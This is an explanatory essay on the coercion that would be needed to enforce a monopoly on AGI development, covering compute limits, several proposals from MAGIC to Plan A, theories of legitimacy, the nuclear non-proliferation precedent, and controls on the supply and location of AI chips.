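# Enforcing a Monopoly on AGI Development: The Coercion Required and Its Cost to Legitimacy

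## What an exclusive AGI project is and who has proposed one

An exclusive AGI project is a single organisation that may develop artificial intelligence beyond a set level while law or force keeps everyone else below it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than people at all of it. No exclusive project exists today. Researchers have proposed designs for one since at least 2023, mostly because they fear that companies and states racing towards superintelligence will lose control of what they build. An earlier precedent is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority.

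Every such design needs an enforcement apparatus, meaning the laws, agencies, monitoring systems and forces that stop everyone else from developing AGI. The designs tend to describe the project in more detail than the apparatus. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a worldwide monopoly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, but said in the abstract that they would not address the specific rules needed to enforce it.

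### Compute, FLOP and training runs

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In a training run, a computer adjusts the weights step by step until the model performs well on its training material. Using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and compute is the computing power that performs these operations. The totals are so large that they are written in powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by twenty-four zeros.

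Nvidia's H100, a chip that planners often use as a unit of computing power, performs around 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and perhaps half that in a well-run cluster. At the lower rate, sixteen H100s would need about two weeks for a training run of 10^22 FLOP and about four years for one of 10^24 FLOP. A hundred thousand H100s would finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in under eight months.

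Planners put their limits on compute because nobody agrees on exactly what counts as AGI, and testing a model after training is too late if the training itself was the dangerous step. A FLOP limit applies before the run starts. Hausenloy and colleagues add that every kind of AI needs computing power, and that chips, unlike algorithms or data, are physical and easy to detect.

Any fixed limit on training computation becomes looser as algorithms grow more efficient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, training that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a job that now occupies sixteen chips for four years will take them two weeks. Hausenloy and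 colleagues would lower the limit as algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that reduces the computation needed for training.

### Why have only one

Much of the case for a single project rests on the claim that it would reduce racing. Safety work takes time and reduces performance, a burden researchers call the safety tax, so a developer that does it can lose to one that does not. Removing the competitors should remove the pressure to skimp on safety. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought found this reasoning weaker than it looks. Regulation might calm a race among Western firms without merging them, and teams inside a merged project can still race each other. Competition also gives firms a reason to scrutinise one another and publish safety work, and a merger would remove that reason. An American merger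 might even intensify the international race by pushing China to merge its own projects.

A single project also gives thieves fewer targets. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it. One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government would probably give it the best protection it could. But it would also be a more valuable target, and Forethought warns that it might draw heavier and earlier attacks. Merging the companies would not fix their supply chains either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation of security at the AI frontier, found that American data centres relied on Chinese manufacturers for key components, and argues that the country must solve such problems whether or not it launches a national project.

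An exclusive project would also have more time to pause, an advantage that depends on exclusivity more than the others do. Planners worry most about the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI systems may speed up AI research. A developer without rivals could pause during that period to do safety work. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, thinks that pauses of even a few months could be very valuable. How long a pause can last depends on who else is still developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

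By those estimates, merging the American companies would ease racing at home but gain little time, so designs meant to gain years have to extend the ban to countries that never agreed to it. Forethought's best guess in 2024 was that even a single Western project would do net harm by concentrating power, though its researchers called that guess very uncertain.

### What each plan would forbid

MAGIC, now a historical proposal, is the clearest example. It would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. States that signed its treaty would outlaw training runs above 10^24 FLOP anywhere else and require cloud-computing companies to block them. They would also keep a directory of AI chips and deny the chips, their designs and the equipment for making them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues thought domestic enforcement would need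 no new monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they run. But this wouldn't cover firms that train models in their own data centres.

MacAskill's plan is nicknamed "Intelsat for AGI" after the intergovernmental body that once ran communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, four countries essential to the chip industry. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would promise not to train any model above 10^27 FLOP unless the project approved and could check that the model was not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. In practice this is a licence requirement with a threshold a thousand times higher than MAGIC's cap, and a company could still train a very large model for a narrower purpose.

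A country outside the treaty is in "good standing" if it makes no unapproved training run above the limit and launches no attacks on members. It then receives a share of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that nobody will use the technology against its sovereignty. Members cut off AI-related trade with non-members that are not in good standing, and only members may buy frontier chips.

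The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone, since these need a simple majority. Major decisions, including those on enforcement, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but would need support to pass them. MacAskill wants a monopoly on AGI, at least in the short term, but also wants no single country to control superintelligence, and this voting power is in tension with the second aim. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept less influence, and has also become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because of a growing belief that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

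A single Western or purely American project would forbid less than a global one. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a version in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and identifies seven safety features that would reduce the risks. The prohibition would apply to other Western developers, whose computing power the project would probably absorb. It would not bind China, which would keep competing, so any exclusivity beyond the West would have to come from export controls, secrecy and speed.

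Two newer plans would require much of the same monitoring and enforcement without an exclusive project. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that would halt frontier AI development worldwide. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit all training runs above 10^24 FLOP, including its own, and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. Nobody could keep more computing hardware than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement impossible to verify. The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored development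 project as one of the conditions for lifting it, so the halt could end in something close to an exclusive project.

Plan A would let many developers keep working. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a scenario called *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the plan works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. The planners expect to find 98.5 per cent of those. The governments then move the chips into licensed data centres that each side's auditors may inspect. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training AI there under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate.

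The companies also have to publish their AI research so that others can catch up. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, says that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible. Under the plan, each country regulates its own companies and lets the other countries verify this, so there is no single global regulator. Its authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent.

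| Plan | Who may work at the frontier | Limit on everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | One multinational laboratory | 10^24 FLOP |
| Intelsat for AGI | One project, with companies under contract | 10^27 FLOP without approval |
| Single Western or US project | One project in the West; China carries on | No agreed figure |
| MIRI's draft agreement (2025) | Nobody | 10^24 FLOP, with approval needed from 10^22 |
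| Plan A (2026) | Many companies in monitored data centres | A shared ceiling that rises over time |

Any serious limit on frontier AI development would therefore require much of the same coercion as an exclusive project, because somebody has to count chips, audit data centres and cap training runs. Exclusivity adds a ban on rivals who are able and willing to follow the same safety rules. It also exempts the project from the limit it imposes on others, whereas MIRI's coalition would have to obey its own limit.

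### Monopoly in law and monopoly in fact

MacAskill would accept a monopoly "de facto or de jure", and the two require different kinds of force. A de jure monopoly exists when a rule makes everyone else's frontier work illegal. A de facto monopoly exists when nobody else can do the work, whether or not it is legal, because the project has the chips, the staff or a long enough lead.

A poorly policed ban on rival AGI projects may not create a monopoly, because it leaves room for covert projects, which their owners hide from the enforcers. A project can also have a monopoly without a ban if it is far enough ahead, but a six-month lead does not last, and an advantage in chips shrinks as training gets cheaper.

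A worldwide monopoly has to combine legal prohibition with restrictions on access to hardware. MAGIC's prohibition binds only the states that sign. Against other states, its members can use export controls, which keep hardware out but don't make anything illegal there. Members can prosecute a company that breaks the ban at home, but a government that never signed has broken no promise, so the project's backers can only bargain with it, cut off its supply of chips or attack it.

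### Whom the project would have to stop

Domestic firms come first because they are nearest the frontier. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues quoted an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than a hundred actors worldwide, and probably about thirty, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. That is a short list for a regulator, although Hausenloy and colleagues expected it to grow as chips got cheaper.

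Allies' cooperation is harder to secure than it looks. According to MacAskill, if the United States went ahead without the chip-making countries, they could withhold chips or the lithography machines used to make them, sell to China instead, bar their citizens from American projects, or start their own joint programme modelled on Airbus. This is why the Intelsat plan offers them founding seats and equity in return for their cooperation.

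Domestic courts have no power over rival states, above all China, which have the most to fear from being shut out. MIRI and the AI Futures Project would therefore both make China a joint enforcer. MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founder. A purely Western project would exclude China, so it could only threaten China or try to deny it the means to build AGI.

Small groups matter little while frontier training takes thousands of chips, but they matter more as training gets cheaper. Scher and colleagues warn that on present trends ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and say that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

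The last group is people who leave the project. They know its methods, and Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. MAGIC would threaten staff with prison for leaking secrets and bar them from similar work after they left. Plan A has much less need for such rules because its research is public.

### Where governments and companies stand at the end of 2026

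American policy leans against a single project. The White House page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a race for global dominance in which the advantage goes to whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem". Newsday (2026) reported that an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if the developer volunteers. The order's text, as quoted by the Washington Examiner, says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the White House announced a further order and an accord with industry on 29 September. The Genesis Mission of November 2025 is a federal platform for scientific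 data, which Fortune (2025) described as a joint effort with companies and universities, and it excludes nobody from AI research.

There has been some movement toward government control of AI companies. Early in 2026 the Department of War clashed with Anthropic over military use of AI, which brought the question of nationalisation into public view, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. In June Trump spoke warmly of a government "partnership" in the AI companies, which aligned him with Senator Bernie Sanders on partial government ownership, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. In November PBS News carried a report that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, a nominally independent body, to report to it informally. The Cairo Review article finds that the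 American and Chinese governments are both tightening their oversight, and that whether they take full control depends on how much risk they come to see. A RAND paper, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, advises Washington not to commit to a single path yet and to invest now in keeping its options open.

The companies have cooperated with the government but remained separate. In May, Google and Microsoft were among those that agreed to let the government examine their models for national security purposes, a much smaller concession than handing over their chips.

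### The tasks of enforcement

Anyone trying to build an exclusive project today would have to complete several tasks, in roughly this order. The early tasks provide information needed for the later ones, which also require more force.

1. Control the supply of AI chips and find out where the existing ones are.
2. Detect training runs that their owners keep small, hide or spread over many sites.
3. Stop private companies and unapproved research at home.
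4. Screen the project's staff, and restrict what they may do after they leave.
5. Inspect suspected sites in states that do not consent.
6. Impose sanctions on states that carry on regardless and, if those fail, turn to sabotage or military force.

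## How to judge whether the coercion is legitimate

All of these tasks involve coercion, which Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Enforcers can coerce a developer in three main ways. They can threaten a penalty, such as prison under a law against unlicensed training runs. They can impose the penalty. Or they can physically prevent the act by seizing the chips or cutting off the power, which works even on someone who isn't afraid of prison.

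Philosophers disagree about whether coercion is fundamentally about threats or about the power to stop people from acting. In Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises it, one party credibly threatens a consequence that makes an action less attractive, and the other refrains partly for that reason. *Coercion as enforcement* defends the older view, based on the power to stop people. That view suits AGI enforcement better, since a developer who ignores every threat still can't train a model without chips.

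Export controls are a borderline case. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counted prevention as force only if the person could otherwise have done the thing "by himself alone". By that definition, refusing to sell chips to a country that could never have made them does not coerce the country, although the law behind the refusal coerces the manufacturer. The refusal still needs a justification, because a chip embargo penalizes disobedience and rewards compliance, which the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane count as part of ruling.

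"The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. An AGI enforcer could have either kind without the other. People might applaud a popular government for seizing laboratories it had no right to seize, or hate an inspectorate that was fair and careful. A coercive measure's cost to legitimacy is how much of either kind the enforcer loses by using it.

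### What four theories would ask of an AGI monopoly

Max Weber's *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defines the state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Weber used "legitimate" to mean "considered to be legitimate". People obey partly out of fear and hope of reward, but also because they accept custom, a leader's personal gifts (charisma) or legality, which is the belief that the rules are valid and the officials competent. A new AGI authority would have no custom behind it, and would be fragile if it depended on one admired leader. It would have to rely on legality, so chip makers, engineers and foreign officials would need to accept its orders as valid.

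Weber thought that people's belief in an order's legitimacy makes it more stable than self-interest or habit does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). People who believe an inspectorate is legitimate will declare their chips honestly and report neighbours who don't, while an inspectorate that people only fear has to find undeclared chips itself. But this belief can rest on a falsehood. A project that won support by exaggerating the danger of its rivals would be legitimate in Weber's sense and would still have no right to rule.

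In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, John Rawls (1997) argues that political power is proper only when those who use it sincerely believe that their reasons are sufficient, and reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept them too. Those citizens must be able to accept the reasons as free equals, without being dominated or manipulated. Understanding the reasons isn't enough, since Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him for heresy.

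"Uncontrolled superintelligence might kill everyone, including you" is the right kind of reason because it doesn't depend on anyone's religion or party, unlike "our company should win." The condition applies both to a constitution and to the particular laws made under it, so each later order to close a laboratory would need its own justification, even if the founding statute were sound. Secrecy makes the condition harder to meet, because a rival can't judge whether the reason is a good one if the evidence that its training run is dangerous is classified.

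In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked how anyone could be justified in subjecting their own will to another's. His answer, the "normal justification thesis" (quoted in full in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), is that an authority is legitimate over people who would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. Acting rightly in the matter must also be more important than deciding for oneself. The authority's directives then replace people's own weighing of those reasons.

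This theory strongly supports some limit on AI development. The head of an AI company already has an overwhelming reason not to cause a catastrophe, but may not be able to tell which training run is dangerous, and may keep going only because competitors do. A regulator that sees every company's results and can stop them all at once would help each company act on that reason. The theory's support for exclusivity is weaker. By its test, an order to shut down does not help a careful developer who is willing to follow the same safety rules, unless the regulator can show that having several careful developers is itself dangerous. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* objects that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. The objection matters here because a body of unelected experts could pass Raz's test simply by being right.

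Buchanan and Keohane wrote about international bodies, so their account fits a multinational project best. They first reject three simple standards. The consent of states isn't enough, because many governments abuse their own citizens and so lack the legitimacy to confer it on others, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democracies is better but still insufficient. A weak democracy can hardly refuse to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), because staying out would harm it so much, and consent given under that pressure is barely voluntary. Global democracy is out of reach because no worldwide political community exists to practise it.

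"The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" proposes a "Complex Standard" for judging an institution. Democratic states should continue to consent to it. The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, must deliver benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and must follow its own procedures and pursue its own goals. It must also release enough information for outsiders to check whether it meets these conditions and to contest its aims.

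MacAskill's Intelsat plan would have trouble with consent for the same reason as the WTO. A small country that declined to join or to stay in good standing would lose its AI-related trade, so its signature would be weak evidence that it had freely consented. The benefit condition is comparative, so the monopoly's legitimacy would be in doubt if a feasible alternative did significantly more good. Supporters of an exclusive project would therefore have to show that MIRI's halt or Plan A would work less well or isn't feasible. Openness may be the hardest condition to meet, because a project guarding its weights from thieves has good reasons for secrecy that it could also use as excuses. Buchanan and Keohane had in mind institutions that generally don't wield coercive power themselves, so a body that could send inspectors into data centres, or ask for air strikes on them, should have to meet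 further conditions as well as theirs.

### Coercing people who have no vote

A citizen whose government closes an AI company can sue, campaign and vote for a party that would reopen it, but a foreigner under the same government's chip embargo can do none of this. Rawls framed his account of legitimacy for citizens who share ultimate political power in a society they enter by birth and leave by death, and foreigners have no share in that power. Democracy at home doesn't solve the problem, because elected governments answer to their own people. Buchanan and Keohane consider this a deep flaw, and point out that democracies also tend to be richer and stronger than other states. A system based on their consent could therefore work against the world's poorest people.

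Defenders of enforcement can reply that the dangerous developer is coercing foreigners too, or at least gambling with their lives. If a laboratory in one country builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, people everywhere may die, and most of them had no vote in that country either. John Stuart Mill held that society may interfere with a person's liberty only for self-protection, and Immanuel Kant defended coercion that stops someone from hindering another's freedom. Both arguments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, allow force against someone who threatens others, even without that person's consent. A democratic vote doesn't give a country the right to impose the risk. Buchanan and Keohane observe that a body set up to restrain unjust wars doesn't become illegitimate because a democracy waging such a war opposes it.

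The reply is good, but it justifies less than an exclusive project needs. It justifies stopping a dangerous training run, not banning a safe one or keeping the profits of AGI for the founders. It also applies to the project itself, which would be taking the same gamble with the same people's lives. Nor does it settle who decides that a run is dangerous. A government that declares its competitor's laboratory a threat to humanity is judging its own case. Kant thought that people without a common government lack a judge competent to settle their disputes about rights, and states are in roughly that position.

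### Six tests

The four theories disagree about what makes power rightful, but they suggest a common set of questions to ask of any particular measure.

1. **Legal authority.** Does a law or treaty that binds the people concerned permit the measure? For foreigners, this usually means a treaty that their own state has ratified.
2. **Necessity.** Would a milder measure protect people as well? For an exclusive project, the milder measure to beat is a set of safety rules that everyone has to follow.
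3. **Proportion.** Does the harm that the measure prevents outweigh the harm it does?
4. **Accountability.** Can the people affected hold the enforcers to a standard? Buchanan and Keohane break this into a standard to meet, information about whether the enforcers meet it, and the ability to impose a cost if they don't. They add that it matters who holds this power: the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.
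5. **Equal application.** Does the enforcer obey the rule? An exclusive project is exempt from the ban by definition, so it can pass only in part, by accepting the safety rules and inspections that it would impose on others.
6. **Reversibility.** If the measure proves mistaken or unnecessary, can people undo it? A licence rule can expire. A bombed laboratory can't have its dead staff back, and a project that reached superintelligence first might hold a lead that nobody could ever take away.

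Proportionality is a weaker restraint on enforcers when the feared harm is extinction. Suppose closing one university laboratory would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. In a world of eight billion people, that would save 800 lives on average, which seems ample reason to close a laboratory. But nobody can estimate so small a probability, and an official who wanted to close the laboratory could always suggest one. Judgments of legitimacy therefore have to depend more on the other tests.

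Few real institutions would pass all six tests, and one that fails a test may still be legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane similarly hold that the more of their own criteria an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

### The nuclear treaty's unequal bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the closest existing case of a worldwide rule that lets a few states keep a dangerous technology and forbids it to the rest. The treaty's text, on the United Nations disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, the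 treaty preserves all members' right to peaceful nuclear energy, promises help in developing it, and commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The treaty does well on legal authority. The UN General Assembly backed it by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1969, a reprint of the resolution). But the treaty binds only the states that joined, and India, Israel and Pakistan never did. It also does fairly well on proportion, because it leaves civilian reactors alone and requires inspectors to avoid hampering economic development.

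The Non-Proliferation Treaty gets a mixed result on necessity. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons plausibly required a ban with inspections. It is less clear that safety required permanent exceptions for five countries. The cut-off date selected the countries that already had the bomb, regardless of whether there was reason to trust them with it. The best defence of the exceptions is that the five would not have signed without them.

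The NPT plainly fails on equal application, because only the states without nuclear weapons have to accept inspections. Accountability is also unequal. Those states answer to the IAEA, while the nuclear powers' duty to negotiate disarmament has no deadline, inspector or penalty. Members can complain at a review conference every five years or so, but the last three ended without an agreed outcome. At the latest, in May 2026, the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites, diplomats told the Arms Control Association (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Many states wanted the conference to express concern at the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. The members agreed on no statement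 about the attacks, in which two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, had bombed a member that was under inspection. In November, Khotcholava (2026), writing for the UN's disarmament research institute, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is reversible for a single state, which can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Changing the treaty's division between nuclear-weapon states and other states is far harder. Any amendment needs the approval of all the nuclear-weapon states in the treaty and every other treaty member on the IAEA's board. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, which gave up the chance to renegotiate it when it expired.

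So a rule can last for more than half a century while openly favouring its enforcers, provided that the others consented and got something in return. That bargain would be harder to offer under an AGI monopoly. The treaty could forbid bombs and permit reactors, but a general AI system has no such clean division between military and peaceful uses, and outsiders would have to accept whatever access the project gave them. MacAskill's profit shares and promises of model access are meant to compensate outsiders, as the reactors did under the treaty.

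### When survival and legitimacy disagree

Many arguments about an AGI monopoly come from judging it by two different standards. Under the survival standard, all that matters is whether a policy lowers the chance of extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Under the legitimacy standard, what matters is whether people acquire and use power in ways that those subject to it could accept. The disagreement is old. Thomas Hobbes held that a sovereign is legitimate as long as it protects its subjects, even if they submitted under threat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams agreed that security comes first but thought it was not enough, because a state must also justify how it provides security.

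Suppose a government secretly sabotages every rival AI project, builds AGI safely and then prevents anyone else from building it dangerously. It passes the survival standard but fails almost every test of legitimacy. Now suppose the world's democracies ratify an equal, open and carefully limited ban that they cannot verify. Covert projects continue, and one causes the catastrophe. The ban had consent and fair procedures, but it fails the survival standard. It doesn't fully meet the legitimacy standard either, since for Buchanan and Keohane an institution that can't do its job has a weaker claim to rule. Their account of legitimacy includes effectiveness, while consent counts toward the survival standard only where it makes a policy work better.

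A ban that is seen as illegitimate would often be harder to enforce. States that regard it as theft have more reason to hide chips, and support that rests only on fear can vanish when the threat stops being credible. The survival standard also depends on what counts as a "comparable catastrophe". If a permanent worldwide dictatorship counts, anyone applying the standard has to worry about unaccountable power too, which brings the two standards closer together. If only extinction counts, a dictatorship that kept everyone alive would pass the survival standard.

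Buchanan and Keohane allow an exception that defenders of an AGI project could use. An institution that fails one or two of their main criteria might still be legitimate if it had no feasible alternative, if doing without it would be "sufficiently grim", and if it had the means and the will to correct its faults. People who expect uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone will think the outlook grim enough. They would still have to show that a halt or a shared ceiling is not feasible, and the evidence on that is uncertain, though even Plan A considers it unlikely to happen. The last condition is harder for a monopoly to meet, because the pressure to correct faults usually comes from rivals and outside critics, and the project would have removed its rivals.

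## Controlling the supply and location of AI chips

Few companies can make the chips that frontier AI needs, so plans to restrict AI usually start with the chip supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors inside them. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which keeps the processor supplied with data. A government with authority over any of these suppliers can keep the best chips from most of the world.

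### How many chips a forbidden training run needs

The number of chips that enforcers must find depends on where they set the limit on training. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, around 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum, sixteen of them perform 6.4 × 10^15. A training run of 10^22 operations would then take them about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. The other rows of this table are calculated the same way, using the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen chips.

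| Training run | H100 chips | Time | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 16 | 18 days | $500,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 | 5 years | $500,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 90 days | $10 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 90 days | $10 billion |

MIRI's draft agreement lets anyone keep sixteen chips unmonitored. Those chips could reach the agreement's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks, but would need five years to reach its ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate one week and two years, because they assume slightly better use of the chips and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed.

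These rules leave a gap for models that already exist. Anyone can download the weights of many powerful models and train them further, so the agreement bans this above 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen chips, which the agreement doesn't monitor, would reach that limit in about six months.

A ban at 10^24 FLOP is also much harder to police than one at 10^27. A three-month run of 10^27 FLOP needs hundreds of megawatts of electricity, while one of 10^24 FLOP needs only 320 chips, which would fit in an ordinary server room. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about sites equivalent to 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their proposed ban therefore starts at a scale where they doubt that anyone could reliably find the hardware.

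### Controlling new chips

Under Plan A, the United States and China would order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and both would send auditors to check. MIRI's agreement would require tracking each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly until it reached a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

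Members of MIRI's proposed agreement could normally sell each other chips, but sales of chip-making equipment would need unanimous approval from an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because AI chips typically last only a few years, while a country that joined, built factories and then left could go on making new chips for much longer. The Council could also cap the world's annual output to prevent any member from stockpiling chips and then rushing to superintelligence before the others could react.

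No international inspectorate does any of this today. The United States does restrict exports of advanced chips to China, under rules it introduced in October 2022 and tightened a year later, and the restrictions extend to ASML's most advanced machines. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these controls depend on officials knowing who uses a chip after its sale but give them no way to find out.

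Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem for any treaty because it makes most AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

The supply chain may also become less concentrated, because American controls give China a reason to build its own. Huawei already designs AI chips in China, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can produce them. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan described a Chinese effort to develop nearly every segment of the industry domestically in response to the controls.

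### Registering buyers and data centres

Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips to register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would also need permission to resell the chips. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares this to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections.

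MIRI's register would be more detailed. Within 120 days, every member would have to list the location, type and quantity of all chips in clusters above the 16-chip limit, with serial numbers where possible, and update the list at least every 90 days. Members would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so owners could not write off working chips as scrap.

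The closest existing rule is the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office. It took effect on 15 January. An exporter seeking a licence must describe how the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and guards the building, and must list intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared.

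Alexander cites these requirements as evidence that the US government has already adopted controls that people would call dystopian if Plan A proposed them. But they apply only to exports to China and Macau, and only to chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which is closely related to the H100. A company that buys 100,000 chips for a data centre in Texas doesn't have to meet any of them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required reports about clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

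### Finding the chips already sold

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google has about a quarter of the total, the equivalent of around five million H100s, which implies a world total of roughly 20 million.

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It assumes that most are in data centres too big to hide and that sales records from Nvidia, TSMC and others would lead to the rest. Nobody has tried such a search, so the estimate is untested. Even if it is right, the remaining 1.5 per cent is about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that a cheating government might keep that many, but calculates that the government would need more than a decade to turn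 them into a decisive advantage. The agreement is meant to have achieved its purpose by then.

Public information would not get investigators close to 98.5 per cent. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that its own database covered 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI clusters by computing power, and only about 2 per cent of the chips Nvidia had designed for China. Governments should do much better because they can demand records that researchers cannot. But a sales record shows who bought a chip, not where it is now. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Some suspect that the rest went to China, but this remains unproven.

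Inspectors could begin with existing technology by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to check that none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also describes chips that report their own location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. A fast enough reply proves that the chip is near a particular server. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracts it can send the replies from somewhere else.

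Location checks of this kind are still mostly a proposal. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require them for export-controlled chips, and the think tank CNAS (2026) recommends them as a way to stop diversion. In early 2026 Congress had dozens of chip-control bills before it and had passed none, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

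### Moving chips to monitored sites

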